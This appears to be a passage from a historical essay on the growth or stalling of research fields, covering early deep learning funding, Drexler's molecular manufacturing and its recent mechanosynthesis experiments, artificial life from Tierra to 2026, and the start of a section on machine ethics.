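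Half a million dollars a year, shared among researchers in several countries, can pay for meetings but not for many salaries. Hinton lists 17 workshops and seven summer schools from 2004 to early 2012, on subjects ranging from cortical learning to the use of graphics chips for machine learning, the topic of a May 2011 meeting. These chips, designed for video games, do many simple calculations at once, which suits neural networks. During the same period, Hinton and his students published a way to train deep networks one layer at a time, and then promoted units whose slope stays at 1 whenever they are active, so the error signal doesn't fade as it passes through them.

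### The 2012 result

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two of Hinton's students, entered a network in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program could offer five guesses per photograph. Theirs missed the right answer for about 15 percent of the photographs, compared with about 26 percent for the next best entry. They had trained the network with backpropagation on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics chips for about a week.

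Computing power and data determined when this could happen. The training method was 26 years old and the network's general design was almost as old, but no university group in 1990 had the photographs or could have processed them, and no patron would have paid what it would have cost to get that result then. CIFAR kept together some of the people who could use the chips and photographs when they arrived. Without the programme, someone else would probably have achieved the same result within a few years, since backpropagation was in the textbooks. The System Development Foundation may have made more difference with less money, because the field was much smaller in 1982 and less able to carry on without it.

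Companies had been following the field but spending little on it. Microsoft sent Hinton three small gifts between 2007 and 2011, all of which he lists as unsolicited. Google gave him $22,250 in 2012. In 2013 it gave a $1 million grant to a group he led and bought the technology of the start-up he had founded with two of his students. Neural networks are now the basis of all the leading AI systems.

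## Molecular manufacturing and the changed meaning of nanotechnology, 1981 to 2026

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of building products atom by atom, using machines about the size of large molecules to hold reactive molecules in chosen positions. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed it at MIT in 1981 and popularized the name "nanotechnology" for it in 1986. Governments have since spent billions of dollars on nanotechnology, but they mostly use the word to mean something else. For more than forty years, advocates of molecular manufacturing had little to show except designs and calculations, whereas even in the 1970s neural network researchers could point to small machines that had learned something.

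### From proteins to harder machines

Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let random thermal motion bring them together. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, proposed holding the molecules in place instead, so that a machine could select which bond to make or break by position alone. Living cells already contain molecular machinery. A bacterium's flagellum, for example, has a rotary motor and a drive shaft. Drexler also listed natural counterparts for struts, cables, bearings, pumps, clamps and production lines.

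He planned two stages. Engineers would first design new proteins that fold into machine parts and assemble themselves in water. Those machines would then build a second generation from densely bonded materials, which could work without water and at extreme temperatures, and could use mechanical arms to force highly reactive molecules into place.

An obvious objection to the first stage was that chemists couldn't yet predict how a natural protein folds. Drexler replied that designers have an easier job than scientists, because they can choose a protein that folds predictably. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10^1300 possible sequences. Even if only one in 10^700 folded predictably, designers would still have about 10^600 to choose from. This argument has held up well. The protein designer Carl Pabo followed it closely in a 1983 article in *Nature*, and later called Drexler a key source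 of his motivation (Toumey 2005, *Apostolic Succession*).

Drexler defended the second stage mainly by analogy. He wrote that each step resembled something nature or technology had already done, and that critics would need some general principle to rule it out. Nobody has found such a principle, but a chemist would also want to know which reactions build the parts, and the 1981 paper didn't specify any. Drexler tried to address this in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), which has chapters on positional uncertainty, errors, and mechanosynthesis, which means making molecules by positioning the reactants mechanically.

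### One reaction and its error rate

Suppose a molecular arm has to attach a small reactive fragment to one carbon atom and not to the carbon atom next to it.

1. The fragment starts out bonded to the tip of the arm.
2. The arm moves the fragment over the target atom.
3. The arm presses down until a second bond forms, between the fragment and the target.
4. The arm pulls back. If the bond to the tip is the weaker of the two, it breaks and the fragment stays behind.

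Heat keeps the arm trembling. At room temperature this matters far more than quantum uncertainty, according to the reference work AccessScience. The tip's typical sideways displacement is √(*kT*/*s*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the absolute temperature, and *s* the arm's stiffness, which is the force needed to push the tip aside by a given distance. The two carbon atoms are about 0.15 nanometres apart (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). If the tip strays more than half that distance, 0.075 nanometres, towards the wrong atom, the fragment is closer to that atom than to the right one. The table gives the chance of this at room temperature.

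| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Typical displacement (nanometres) | Chance of being nearer the wrong atom |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.029 | 1 in 220 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 1 in 9,000 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 1 in 11 million |
| 40 | 0.010 | 1 in 12 trillion |

Modest increases in stiffness improve the odds enormously. A single carbon-carbon bond has a stiffness of about 440 newtons per metre, so a diamond-like arm could plausibly reach the stiffnesses in the lower rows, although it would be much less stiff than one bond because it flexes along its whole length. Halving the absolute temperature has the same effect as doubling the stiffness.

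The error rate has to be very low because the products contain so many atoms. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the simplest "assembler" (a machine for building molecular structures) in *Nanosystems*. It would have about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, and could tolerate one error in 100 million operations. Drexler expected mature systems to reach one error in 10^15 operations. If each atom takes one operation, an error rate of one in 100 million would leave about 18 percent of these assemblers with at least one fault. Building them with an arm that has a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would leave more than 2,000 faults in each.

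In 1981, Drexler proposed reducing errors in molecular manufacturing by inspecting the work. The final error rate is then roughly the rate of mistakes multiplied by the share that inspection misses. If both are one in 10,000, the result is one in 100 million. With checking, some cells make about one error per 10^11 units of DNA copied.

This calculation covers only how accurately the tip can be positioned. It assumes that the fragment bonds to the nearest atom, that the tip then releases it, and that the neighbouring atoms stay in place. The proposal's best-known critic later attacked these assumptions.

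### How "nanotechnology" changed its meaning

McCray (2005), in *Will Small be Beautiful?*, traces the word "nanotechnology" to the proceedings of a 1974 Japanese conference, where it meant machining parts to within a thousandth of a millimetre. Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) applied it to assemblers that could make almost anything. By then, physicists at IBM had invented the scanning tunnelling microscope, which uses a very sharp tip to image single atoms. In 1990 two other IBM researchers reported using one to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms.

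Many chemists, physicists and materials scientists were already studying very small structures, and Mihail Roco, an engineer at the US National Science Foundation, wanted a national programme for this research. In 1991 his budget for research on tiny particles was about $3 million a year. He organised a review of foreign competitors in 1997, and in March 1999 he presented the White House with a plan costing about $500 million a year. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative on 21 January 2000, and that autumn Congress provided $465 million, 72 percent more than the government had spent on such work the year before.

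The official definition covered research at a scale of 1 to 100 nanometres, on structures whose size gives them new properties, and the ability to control matter at the atomic scale. Under that definition, a chemist who made small particles could become a nanotechnologist without changing experiments. Stan Williams, who ran a research group at Hewlett-Packard, told Toumey that he had named it "Quantum Science Research" to avoid any association with Drexler. He and his colleagues eventually adopted the word "nanotechnology" anyway because the public used it so widely. His account is consistent with Drexler's complaint that specialists had relabelled their existing research to share in the excitement, although the two disagreed about almost everything else.

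The Initiative already existed when President George W. Bush signed an act in December 2003 authorising another $3.7 billion for it over four years. Some sources nonetheless date it to 2003, including Muehlhauser, who credits it to Bush.

### Drexler's part in the Initiative

Drexler's supporters say he inspired the Initiative and chemists then hijacked it. In 2004 The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to him, argued that nobody would have heard of nanotechnology without him, and that politicians thought they were paying for his version.

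Historical research supports only part of this. Toumey, an anthropologist, asked leading researchers what had influenced them. Heinrich Rohrer, who shared a Nobel Prize for the scanning tunnelling microscope, said that Drexler had neither inspired him nor influenced his work. Donald Eigler, one of the two researchers who moved the xenon atoms, said that every practising scientist he knew thought Drexler's contributions "wrong at best, dangerous at worse". Drexler's 1981 paper received fewer than ten citations a year until 2001. Toumey found few exceptions besides Pabo.

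The historian McCray credits Drexler with more influence in Washington than in the laboratory. Drexler testified to a Senate subcommittee under Al Gore in 1992, and by 1998 Clinton's science adviser was telling Congress about manufactured objects that could repair themselves. But McCray considers Roco's campaign central. Roco and his allies warned of Japanese and European competition and promised money to physics, chemistry and engineering departments across the country, which gave Congress ordinary reasons to vote for the programme. Drexler probably made politicians more receptive, but Roco was a better lobbyist, and the scientists who received the money were already doing the research.

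### Smalley's two objections

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, was one of the Initiative's most persuasive witnesses in Congress. He had once described himself as "a fan of Eric" and had given Drexler's books to influential people at Rice. Smalley and his colleagues made the prize-winning discovery of carbon-60 in 1985, a year before *Engines of Creation* came out, so Toumey can't be right that the book led to Smalley's Nobel Prize.

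In the September 2001 *Scientific American*, Smalley raised two objections to assemblers. The first, "fat fingers," was that a chemical reaction involves many atoms around the one that moves. A machine would need many manipulators in the same spot to control them all, and they wouldn't all fit because they are made of atoms too. The second, "sticky fingers," was that an atom would bond to the manipulator holding it, so the machine often couldn't let go.

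Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In his designs, one tool carries one reactive molecule, and the shape and chemistry of the surroundings guide the reaction, much as they do in an enzyme. A ribosome builds proteins without a finger on each atom. He also thought Smalley was attacking the idea of a machine that could build anything. In a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2015), he pointed out that *Engines of Creation* had explicitly denied that assemblers could do that.

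Drexler and Smalley continued their argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but said that they need water and can't make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler answered that his advanced machines would work without water and would position molecules to make them react, rather than relying on solvents and random motion as ordinary chemistry does. Smalley didn't believe that pushing two molecules together would reliably produce the intended reaction. He ended by accusing Drexler and his followers of having "scared our children" with stories of runaway machines.

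Smalley's "fat fingers" objection fails against the design Drexler described. His "sticky fingers" objection means that the reaction needs a suitable pair of bonds, because the tip releases its load only if its bond to the load breaks before the load's bond to the workpiece. But enzymes and ribosomes are evidence only for the first stage of Drexler's plan, which works in water, and most of what made molecular manufacturing exciting belonged to the second stage. Neither Drexler nor Smalley had an experiment that could show whether mechanically guided reactions work reliably in a vacuum.

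### A cancelled study and a cautious review

According to The New Atlantis, a draft of the 2003 act required an independent study of whether molecular manufacturing was technically sound, with a timeline and a research agenda if it was. Late in the process, someone changed the subject of the study to "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules assemble themselves. Chemists had already achieved that, so the study could no longer settle whether Drexler's proposal was sound.

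Drexler's supporters blamed the study's removal on the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented companies in mainstream nanotechnology. Its president, Mark Modzelewski, ridiculed the accusation as the fantasy of "denizens of their mom's basements". But another Alliance official had already told a reporter that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the study.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the proposal in 2006 as part of a wider report on the Initiative. According to Drexler's summary, which The New Atlantis later reproduced and called fair, the committee found that the analysis used accepted physics and addressed the main technical questions. It also concluded that experiments, not calculations, would have to settle those questions, and that such experiments deserved support. The committee's assessment was more favorable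 than Smalley's, but it did not endorse the factories Drexler had in mind.

The recommendation had little effect. The same article, written around 2009, reported that none of the federal money had gone to the experiments the council wanted. The physicist Richard Jones replied in a comment that there had been a lot of work on chemical reactions under scanning tunnelling microscopes, and that the Initiative had no doubt funded some of it. He added that this approach had proved harder and less useful than people had expected.

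### Mechanically guided reactions in 2025 and 2026

The most direct experiments on Drexler's idea come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. It grew out of Nanofactory Corporation, which Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017, according to a biography in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. Its researchers include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two of the best-known advocates of molecular manufacturing.

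A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a flat surface, and researchers often can't control how the atoms at the tip are arranged. CBN instead moves a flat-ended silicon chip, on which the product grows, over a surface holding tall molecules. Each molecule serves as both a sharp probe and a chemical tool. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) reported using such a molecule to pull single hydrogen atoms off the chip.

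Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, then used tools to add carbon. Each tool is a small cage of atoms on three legs, with a germanium atom at the top that holds a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine cap. The procedure closely resembles the four-step reaction above:

1. The researchers remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip, which leaves two reactive silicon atoms at the chosen site.
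2. They use a voltage to knock the iodine off the tool, away from the site.
3. They line up the tool with the site, set the voltage to zero, and bring the chip towards the tool and back again, 0.05 nanometres closer each time, until a bond forms between carbon and silicon.
4. As the chip pulls away, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks. The carbon pair stays on the chip and settles between the two silicon atoms.

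This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent, at 4 degrees above absolute zero. The group placed nine carbon pairs in the shape of an X, and also attached new pairs to existing ones to form chains of four carbon atoms. At that rate, nine placements in a row would succeed a little over half the time, and 100 in a row about once in 900 tries.

A second experiment tested whether positioning the tool accurately is enough. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same tool on bare silicon with no prepared site. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many others it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip. Thermal motion can explain little of this at such a low temperature. The bonds holding the carbon pair to the tool and to the chip are almost equally strong, so it is hard to predict which will break. The researchers then made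 a tool with shorter legs and replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which held the carbon pair more tightly. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 attempts at 77 kelvin.

These results partly support both sides of the old debate. The essay *Mechanosynthesis* describes the central issue as whether physics and chemistry allow reliable, position-controlled reactions outside the watery environment of biology. They clearly do for a few reactions, and Smalley was wrong to doubt it. But the outcome depended on choosing the right bonds and preparing the site as well as on position, and Smalley thought Drexler was neglecting that kind of chemistry.

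Researchers are still very far from building an assembler. A run of 163 successes is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2 percent, while Drexler's simplest assembler needed a failure rate of one in 100 million. Each tool molecule makes one transfer before the researchers move to another. A full-sized laboratory microscope does the positioning, and nobody has built a molecular machine that builds anything like itself.

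### Publicity, hostility and the missing experiment

Muehlhauser looked for reasons why molecular manufacturing had grown so slowly and compared it with cryonics, the practice of preserving people at low temperature in the hope that future medicine can revive them. He found three similarities. Advocates of both sought a popular audience before doing much technical work. They also dismissed the established scientists closest to them, chemists for molecular manufacturing and cryobiologists for cryonics. Those scientists then did "boundary work", trying to mark some people or claims as outside proper science.

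Cryonicists faced severe hostility. By one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists changed a professional society's rules to keep cryonicists out, threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The treatment of Drexler's supporters was milder, but a young chemist could easily have noticed it. One critic called their subject "nanoreligion", and the chemist David Jones placed it in the "freak-show" of over-optimistic forecasting.

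The order of events mostly fits Muehlhauser's account. Drexler published a scientific paper first, but it was only four pages long, and *Nanosystems* came six years after the popular book. Publicity also caused resentment because some scientists wrongly assumed it had brought in a lot of money. Muehlhauser was very unsure that any of this made much difference. He thought doubts about whether the technology could work might entirely explain the slow growth of both fields.

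Richard Jones offered good evidence for a technical explanation. He estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research took place in the United States, and said that the American quarrel was irrelevant in China, Korea and Japan. Researchers there were free to pursue molecular manufacturing but went in other directions. Jones also argued that Drexler had drawn the wrong lesson from biology, because molecular machines in water work on different principles from gears and arms. He and Drexler later agreed at least on the practical route. Open Philanthropy lists both among those who expected more from self-assembling molecules than from moving atoms with a microscope. Such molecules are used in DNA nanotechnology, a neighbouring field that did take off.

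Even advocates admitted that they lacked a programme of work. *The nanotechnology we were promised*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped to found, argued that a thousandth of the Initiative's budget, about $1 million a year, would have paid for a thorough feasibility study. But it blamed the unfulfilled promises mainly on the lack of any real plan, and called for milestones to measure progress. Without milestones or a working reaction, a sympathetic chemist had nothing to improve on and a student had no obvious thesis topic.

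The field probably stalled mainly because no one had done the first experiment. Publicity and hostility made this worse by driving away the chemists best able to do that experiment. The lack of public money also mattered, though perhaps less than Drexler's supporters believe. Nanofactory Corporation was already at work in 2008, but its successor didn't report these reactions until 2025, so the work was slow even with a committed owner.

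The recent experiments may be the start of a narrow revival. The paper by Blue and colleagues has 58 authors, all employed by the same company.

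## Artificial life, 1987 to 2026

Artificial life is the attempt to understand life by building things that behave like it. The field had working demonstrations almost from the start, and anyone with a computer could run one, whereas advocates of molecular manufacturing waited decades for a first experiment. Artificial life still has a journal, a society and a yearly conference, but its growth seems to have slowed sharply in the late 1990s, and its central problem is unsolved.

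### Life as it could be

All known life shares a common ancestry, so biologists can't easily tell which of its features are essential and which are accidents of history on Earth. The computer scientist Christopher Langton proposed making other examples of life. He coined the phrase "artificial life" at a 1985 conference at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, and organised the field's first workshop there in September 1987. He called the subject "life as it could be". *What Is Artificial Life Today, and Where Should It Go?* (Dorin and Stepney, 2024) quotes his hope for a theoretical biology that could make "universal statements about life wherever it may be found".

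Langton assumed that life depends on how something is organised, not what it is made of, an idea with roots in cybernetics. *Artificial life* (Gershenson and Čejková, 2021) divides the field into "soft" work in software, "hard" work with robots and "wet" work with chemicals. Most of the work is soft because software is the easiest to build.

The philosopher Carol Cleland doubts that building things can supply a second example of life. In Scientific American's *Life Evolves. Can Attempts to Create ‘Artificial Life’ Evolve, Too?*, she compares wet artificial life to replacing some of a car's metal parts with plastic and calling the result an alternative car. Software has the opposite problem, in her view, because its designers must decide in advance which features of life matter, with only life on Earth to go by. This is a serious objection to universal claims about life, but a weaker one to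 the more modest aim of finding out what evolution does in a medium other than DNA.

### How Tierra worked

The best-known attempt at that was Tierra, a program by the ecologist Thomas Ray. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Ray counted a system as living if it copies itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, which never stops producing new forms. He hoped to set off a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the rapid early diversification of animals.

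Tierra's organisms are short computer programs. They run on a simulated computer, so they can't escape and spread like viruses.

1. Ray wrote one program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, and placed it in a memory with room for about 60,000. The ancestor finds its own beginning and end from tags in its code and subtracts one position from the other to get its length. It then reserves a block of memory that long and copies itself there. The first copy takes 839 steps.
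2. Each new program gets its own simulated processor. A "slicer" gives every program a short burst of computer time in turn, so a program that needs fewer steps to copy itself can leave more descendants.
3. When the memory is 80 percent full, a "reaper" starts deleting programs. Older programs and those that make many errors tend to go first.
4. The system alters about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At that rate, between one in 12 and one in 31 of the ancestor's copies contains a copying error. Other random changes strike the whole memory at a lower rate.

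Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps. One altered bit could turn the tag that marks the ancestor's copying code into the tag that marks the end of the program. A program with this error measures itself as 45 instructions long and gives its offspring only those 45, so the offspring lacks the copying code and can't reproduce alone. But Tierra lets programs run their neighbours' code, though not overwrite it, so the short program finds the nearest matching tag in another program, its host, and uses the copying code there. It has 35 fewer instructions to copy, which saves about 350 steps. If hosts become scarce, the parasites can't find copying code, make errors and die, and the hosts recover.

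An arms race followed, over about a billion steps:

| Program | Length in instructions | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Used its own copying code |
| Parasite | 45 | Ran a neighbour's copying code |
| Resistant host | 79 | Used its own code, and the 45-instruction parasites soon died out around it |
| New parasite | 51 | Got round the host's resistance |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Took over the processors of parasites that ran its code |
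| Social program | 61 | Could copy itself only beside similar programs |
| Cheater | 27 | Sat between social programs and captured their processors |

Ray had designed only the ancestor. He also used Tierra for controlled experiments that would be impossible in a forest. In one, he switched off mutation and put 20 sizes of host together. After 30 million steps, only 8 were left. When he repeated the experiment with one type of parasite added, 16 were left, including the parasite. Ecologists know of similar cases in which a single species keeps a community diverse.

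### Why the novelty ran out

Ray wrote that his programs showed open-ended evolution, but later researchers disagreed. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* describes Tierra and a similar system, Avida, as producing a rich variety of organisms that "ultimately peter out".

Some of the evidence was already in Ray's results. When he favoured small programs, the programs in each run shrank to a minimum length, such as 22, 27 or 30 instructions. The 22-instruction program copied itself in 146 steps, nearly six times as fast as the ancestor, but a program can't become much shorter and still copy itself. Tierra's memory and computer time were the same everywhere, so programs could improve only by copying themselves more efficiently or by exploiting one another. A forest offers many more ways to survive, and new species keep adding to them.

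This explanation is plausible, but others are more pessimistic. Gershenson and Čejková suggest that open-ended evolution might require a system to change its own basic rules, which a formal system can't do. If so, software may never achieve it, and the best hope is chemistry. Stuart Kauffman, one of the field's founders, told Scientific American that he now considers the problem insurmountable. In evolution, old parts keep acquiring new uses. Feathers, for example, kept animals warm before they became useful for flight. Kauffman thinks no theory can predict such changes. Even if he is right, it may still be possible to build a system that produces them, just as Ray built one that produced cheaters he hadn't predicted.

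This is hard to settle because researchers don't agree on how to measure open-ended evolution. The obvious method is to count new types. One of Ray's runs produced 366 different program lengths in 526 million steps, and another produced 1,180 in 2.56 billion. By that count, Tierra was still producing novelty late on, though more slowly. But a program can count as new because of one extra useless instruction. In a run that favoured large programs, some grew beyond 23,000 instructions, but their length alone doesn't show whether they could do anything new.

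Researchers have since built better tools, including a set of measures called MODES. But according to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), some of those measures make sense only in Avida, and there is still no full consensus on a definition of open-ended evolution. Channon's *A Procedure for Testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (2024) proposes a test for just one of several types.

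Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham think measurement is the wrong goal. In *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness* (2024), they argue that a truly open-ended system will eventually do things outside any model of its behaviour, and therefore outside any measure based on that model. They would rather study the mechanisms that produce novelty. The AI paper *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) argues that measurement is both possible and important. Stepney and Hickinbotham are probably right that no single measure will work forever, but one that worked for ten years would have been very useful to this field, because people could have used it to check whether each new system was better than Tierra.

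### What the members thought

In August 2000 about 240 people attended the field's seventh main conference, in Portland, Oregon. The organisers asked them to fill in a web survey about the field's successes, failures and future, and jokingly threatened to ban anyone who didn't from the banquet. Rasmussen, Raven and colleagues (2003), in *Collective Intelligence of the Artificial Life Community on Its Own Successes, Failures*, published the results. Seventy-one people answered, about half of them students or postdocs. They typed short answers in their own words, which the researchers then sorted into categories. These were the most common:

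| Successes | Responses | Failures | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling from the bottom up | 41 | Too little theoretical or experimental grounding | 45 |
| Sharpening the definition of life | 33 | No agreement on which problems to study | 39 |
| Better understanding of evolution | 28 | Too little connection to other sciences | 31 |
| Collaboration between disciplines | 27 | Too little relation to reality | 23 |
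| Better understanding of emergence | 27 | Hype | 17 |

Bottom-up modelling means giving many simple parts their own local rules and seeing what they do together. Emergence is the appearance of patterns that nobody wrote into those rules.

The list of successes is probably less reliable than the list of failures, because the form included sample answers and the researchers noticed that people tended to repeat them, including one about bottom-up modelling. The respondents were also self-selected, so the numbers are only a rough guide to opinion in the field. Still, it is striking that members of a 13-year-old field most often criticised its rigour and many thought it had no agreed direction.

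The survey had no question about what had caused these failures. The closest was about what the field should do, and the most common answers were more collaboration between disciplines (47), more focus on the most important questions (33) and more funding (23). Another 16 responses favored keeping the field a "big tent" for many kinds of work, which would be hard to combine with a tighter focus. Rasmussen and colleagues thought funding was hard to get because the research crossed disciplines and was only loosely tied to any of them.

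People also rated the possible dangers of founding a professional society, including that it "would perpetuate the field after it is no longer useful". On balance they weren't very worried about that, and the International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL) began in 2001.

### A society without departments

ISAL organises the field's conferences and oversees the journal *Artificial Life*, which Langton started in 1993. For years the main conference took place every two years, with a European one in the years between. By 2019 there was a single yearly conference, as dblp's *ISAL Conference on Artificial Life (ALIFE)* records.

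Researchers rarely get jobs in artificial life itself. They usually work in departments of computer science, biology, physics or philosophy, and get much of their funding through those subjects. One proposed benefit of the society was that it would give the work more legitimacy for people with "professional positions in other fields".

Complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, built institutions much more successfully than artificial life did. The two fields took shape in the same part of New Mexico at about the same time, and Ray's Tierra paper appeared in a Santa Fe Institute series on complexity. Li Vigni (2025), in *The Santa Fe Institute’s Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent*, counts more than sixty complexity institutes worldwide by 2012. Over a thousand students attended the Santa Fe Institute's summer schools between 1988 and 2010,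 and some former visitors founded institutes in their own countries. A complexity institute is fairly cheap to set up because it needs little more than offices, computers and a few permanent staff. Artificial life could have used the same model, at least for software. But complexity science had many more potential supporters because it could also offer its methods to people who studied cities, financial markets or the immune system.

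Word frequencies suggest that artificial life stopped spreading in the late 1990s. *The past, present, and future of artificial life*, a 2014 review, reports how often the phrase "artificial life" appears in Google's database of books. Its frequency jumped from 1986, peaked in 1997 and then levelled off. (It peaked even higher around 1821, which the review connects to *Frankenstein*, so the phrase doesn't always refer to the field.) Because the database measures a phrase's share of all words, the field itself may still have been growing slowly.

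### What other fields took over

Rasmussen and colleagues named evolutionary computation and genetic programming, which use mutation and selection to solve engineering problems, as successful spin-offs from artificial life. This gives artificial life too much credit for evolutionary computation, whose main methods were older than the 1987 workshop. Both subjects were narrower than artificial life and easier to recognise and fund. Someone who wanted to evolve a better antenna would understandably prefer a field with a clear test of success.

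Complexity science shares the bottom-up models, and biologists now use them too. According to the 2014 review, many computer models in mainstream biology would have counted as artificial life 20 years earlier, and the field seemed to be "losing its boundaries". Synthetic biology, which redesigns living cells, has produced some of the most striking results in wet work. In the 2010s Craig Venter's team put synthetic genomes into bacteria whose own genomes they had removed, and the cells reproduced. Cleland compares this kind of work to a car with plastic parts, but the resulting cells are plainly alive.

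*Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife* (Harvey, 2024) credits an approach inspired by cybernetics or artificial life with making deep learning possible. This is fair to cybernetics, from which neural networks descended, but much less convincing for artificial life, since backpropagation was already famous before the field's first workshop.

Artificial life went through a milder form of what happened to cybernetics. Other fields absorbed many of its methods, but the original community survived and kept working on open-ended evolution.

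### Has it stalled?

Gershenson and Čejková wrote in 2021 that nobody had solved any of the 14 open problems that came out of the Portland conference. Two decades without a solution is only weak evidence that the field failed, because the problems are enormous and include how life arises from non-living matter. The lack of a common standard is more worrying. In 2023 Scientific American reported that the field still had no shared tenets to guide its work and no standards for evaluating it, which is close to what its members had said in 2000. The field was 36 years old by then, but the astrobiologist Sara Imari Walker called it "preparadigmatic", meaning that it hadn't yet settled on a common framework, as is normal for a new science.

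Witkowski, Ikegami and colleagues argue in *Artificial Life—Next Generation Perspectives* (2020) that a small field can be healthy. They consider the field's diversity crucial and say that many researchers value the community for its creativity and free exchange of ideas. A biologist, a roboticist and a philosopher interested in self-copying systems have few other places to meet, and the field doesn't need to grow if its purpose is to bring them together.

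Dorin and Stepney's 2024 review opened the journal's thirtieth volume, which they called "a milestone worth celebrating". Few of the communities that cybernetics produced in America stayed so well organized for so long. But the review's title asks what artificial life is and where it should go, questions that members of an established science seldom need to ask.

Attendance has grown slowly at best. The organisers of ALIFE 2025, held in Kyoto, told potential exhibitors to expect more than 400 researchers. If that was accurate, attendance had risen by about 2 percent a year since Portland. Some of the increase may reflect the merger with the European conference.

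Artificial life is probably best described as a stable small field that never took off. It appears to replace the people it loses, and it no longer depends on its founders. Its members work in many departments that employ them for other reasons, so no single funder can shut the field down the way the US Air Force nearly shut down von Foerster's laboratory. The same arrangement limits its growth, because every new member has to find a job in another subject and publish work that colleagues there respect.

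### AI models and new money, 2024 to 2026

Artificial life researchers were slow to take up large language models. *From Text to Life* (2024) notes that the previous year's conference had only one paper about them. Researchers have since used AI models to search for lifelike behaviour, which used to require a person to watch many simulations.

*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) introduced a method called ASAL. A researcher types a description of the desired behaviour, and the computer runs a simulation, compares the resulting images with the description, and adjusts the simulation's settings to make the match closer. The comparison uses a model such as CLIP, which converts pictures and text into lists of numbers that are similar when the text fits the picture.

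*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a second AI model, Gemma 3, to look at what the simulation has produced and write the next target, so the search can continue without a person choosing each one. The paper reports "interesting open-ended behaviours". The method is an advance in finding unusual simulations, but it is less clearly a solution to open-ended evolution, because much of the novelty may come from Gemma 3. Stepney and Hickinbotham's objection also applies, since a system could produce something so new that the model has no useful description for it.

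Stepney (2025), in *Towards Origins of Virtual Artificial Life*, finds that nobody has yet achieved the field's main goal of building software that meets all the requirements for life, although there has been significant progress on individual mechanisms and "arguably, partially alive systems".

The clearest new funding is for chemistry. The ALife Newsletter reported in early 2025 that the European Research Council had given €13 million to MiniLife, a six-year project to make a chemical system that grows, divides and evolves. The evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry and three others lead it. The newsletter added that few funded long-term projects try to create life from scratch. MiniLife's researchers are biologists and chemists at several universities, so the grant may do little for the software researchers who make up most of the field.

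ISAL's home page gives no membership figures, so it is unclear whether its membership has grown, but the society is active. In 2025, 12 members stood for six seats on its board (ISAL, 2025). The 2026 conference took place in Waterloo, Canada, and in May 2026 the society planned its first workshop for teachers of the subject, to agree on what students should learn.

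## Machine ethics, 2004 to 2026

Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines that can work out what is right and act on it. The writer Mitchell Waldrop used the name in 1987, but a community only began to form around two meetings of AAAI, the main American AI society, in 2004 and 2005. By then artificial life already had its own journal and society. Machine ethics has stayed small and is more scattered than artificial life. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reports that its papers are spread over a wide range of journals and conferences. Two related fields have grown much larger: AI ethics, and alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend.

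### Kinds of agent and kinds of design

The philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four kinds of ethical agent. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, gives these examples:

1. An ethical impact agent has good or bad effects, whatever its design. Robot camel jockeys in Qatar reduced the demand for slave boys to ride the camels.
2. An implicit ethical agent has safety or reliability built in. A cash machine gives out the right amount of money, but nothing in its program represents honesty.
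3. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to different situations and works out what to do when they conflict. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, with their three laws, are of this kind.
4. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and thoughts that are about things, as normal adult humans do.

Moor wanted the field to aim for explicit ethical agents, because cash machines were too easy a goal and conscious robots might never exist. He proposed comparing a robot's decisions with human judgements and, above all, asking the robot to justify its decisions.

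In a 2009 book, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen described three ways to build a moral machine, which Formosa and Ryan explain in *Making Moral Machines*. In a top-down design, programmers write in a moral theory, such as choosing whatever produces the most happiness. In a bottom-up design, the machine generalises from many cases that have already been judged, much as a neural network learns to recognise cats. A hybrid design combines the two approaches. Ronald Arkin's design for military robots starts with the laws of war as fixed constraints, and a second module can tighten them based on the results of an action.

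### A medical adviser that learned from four cases

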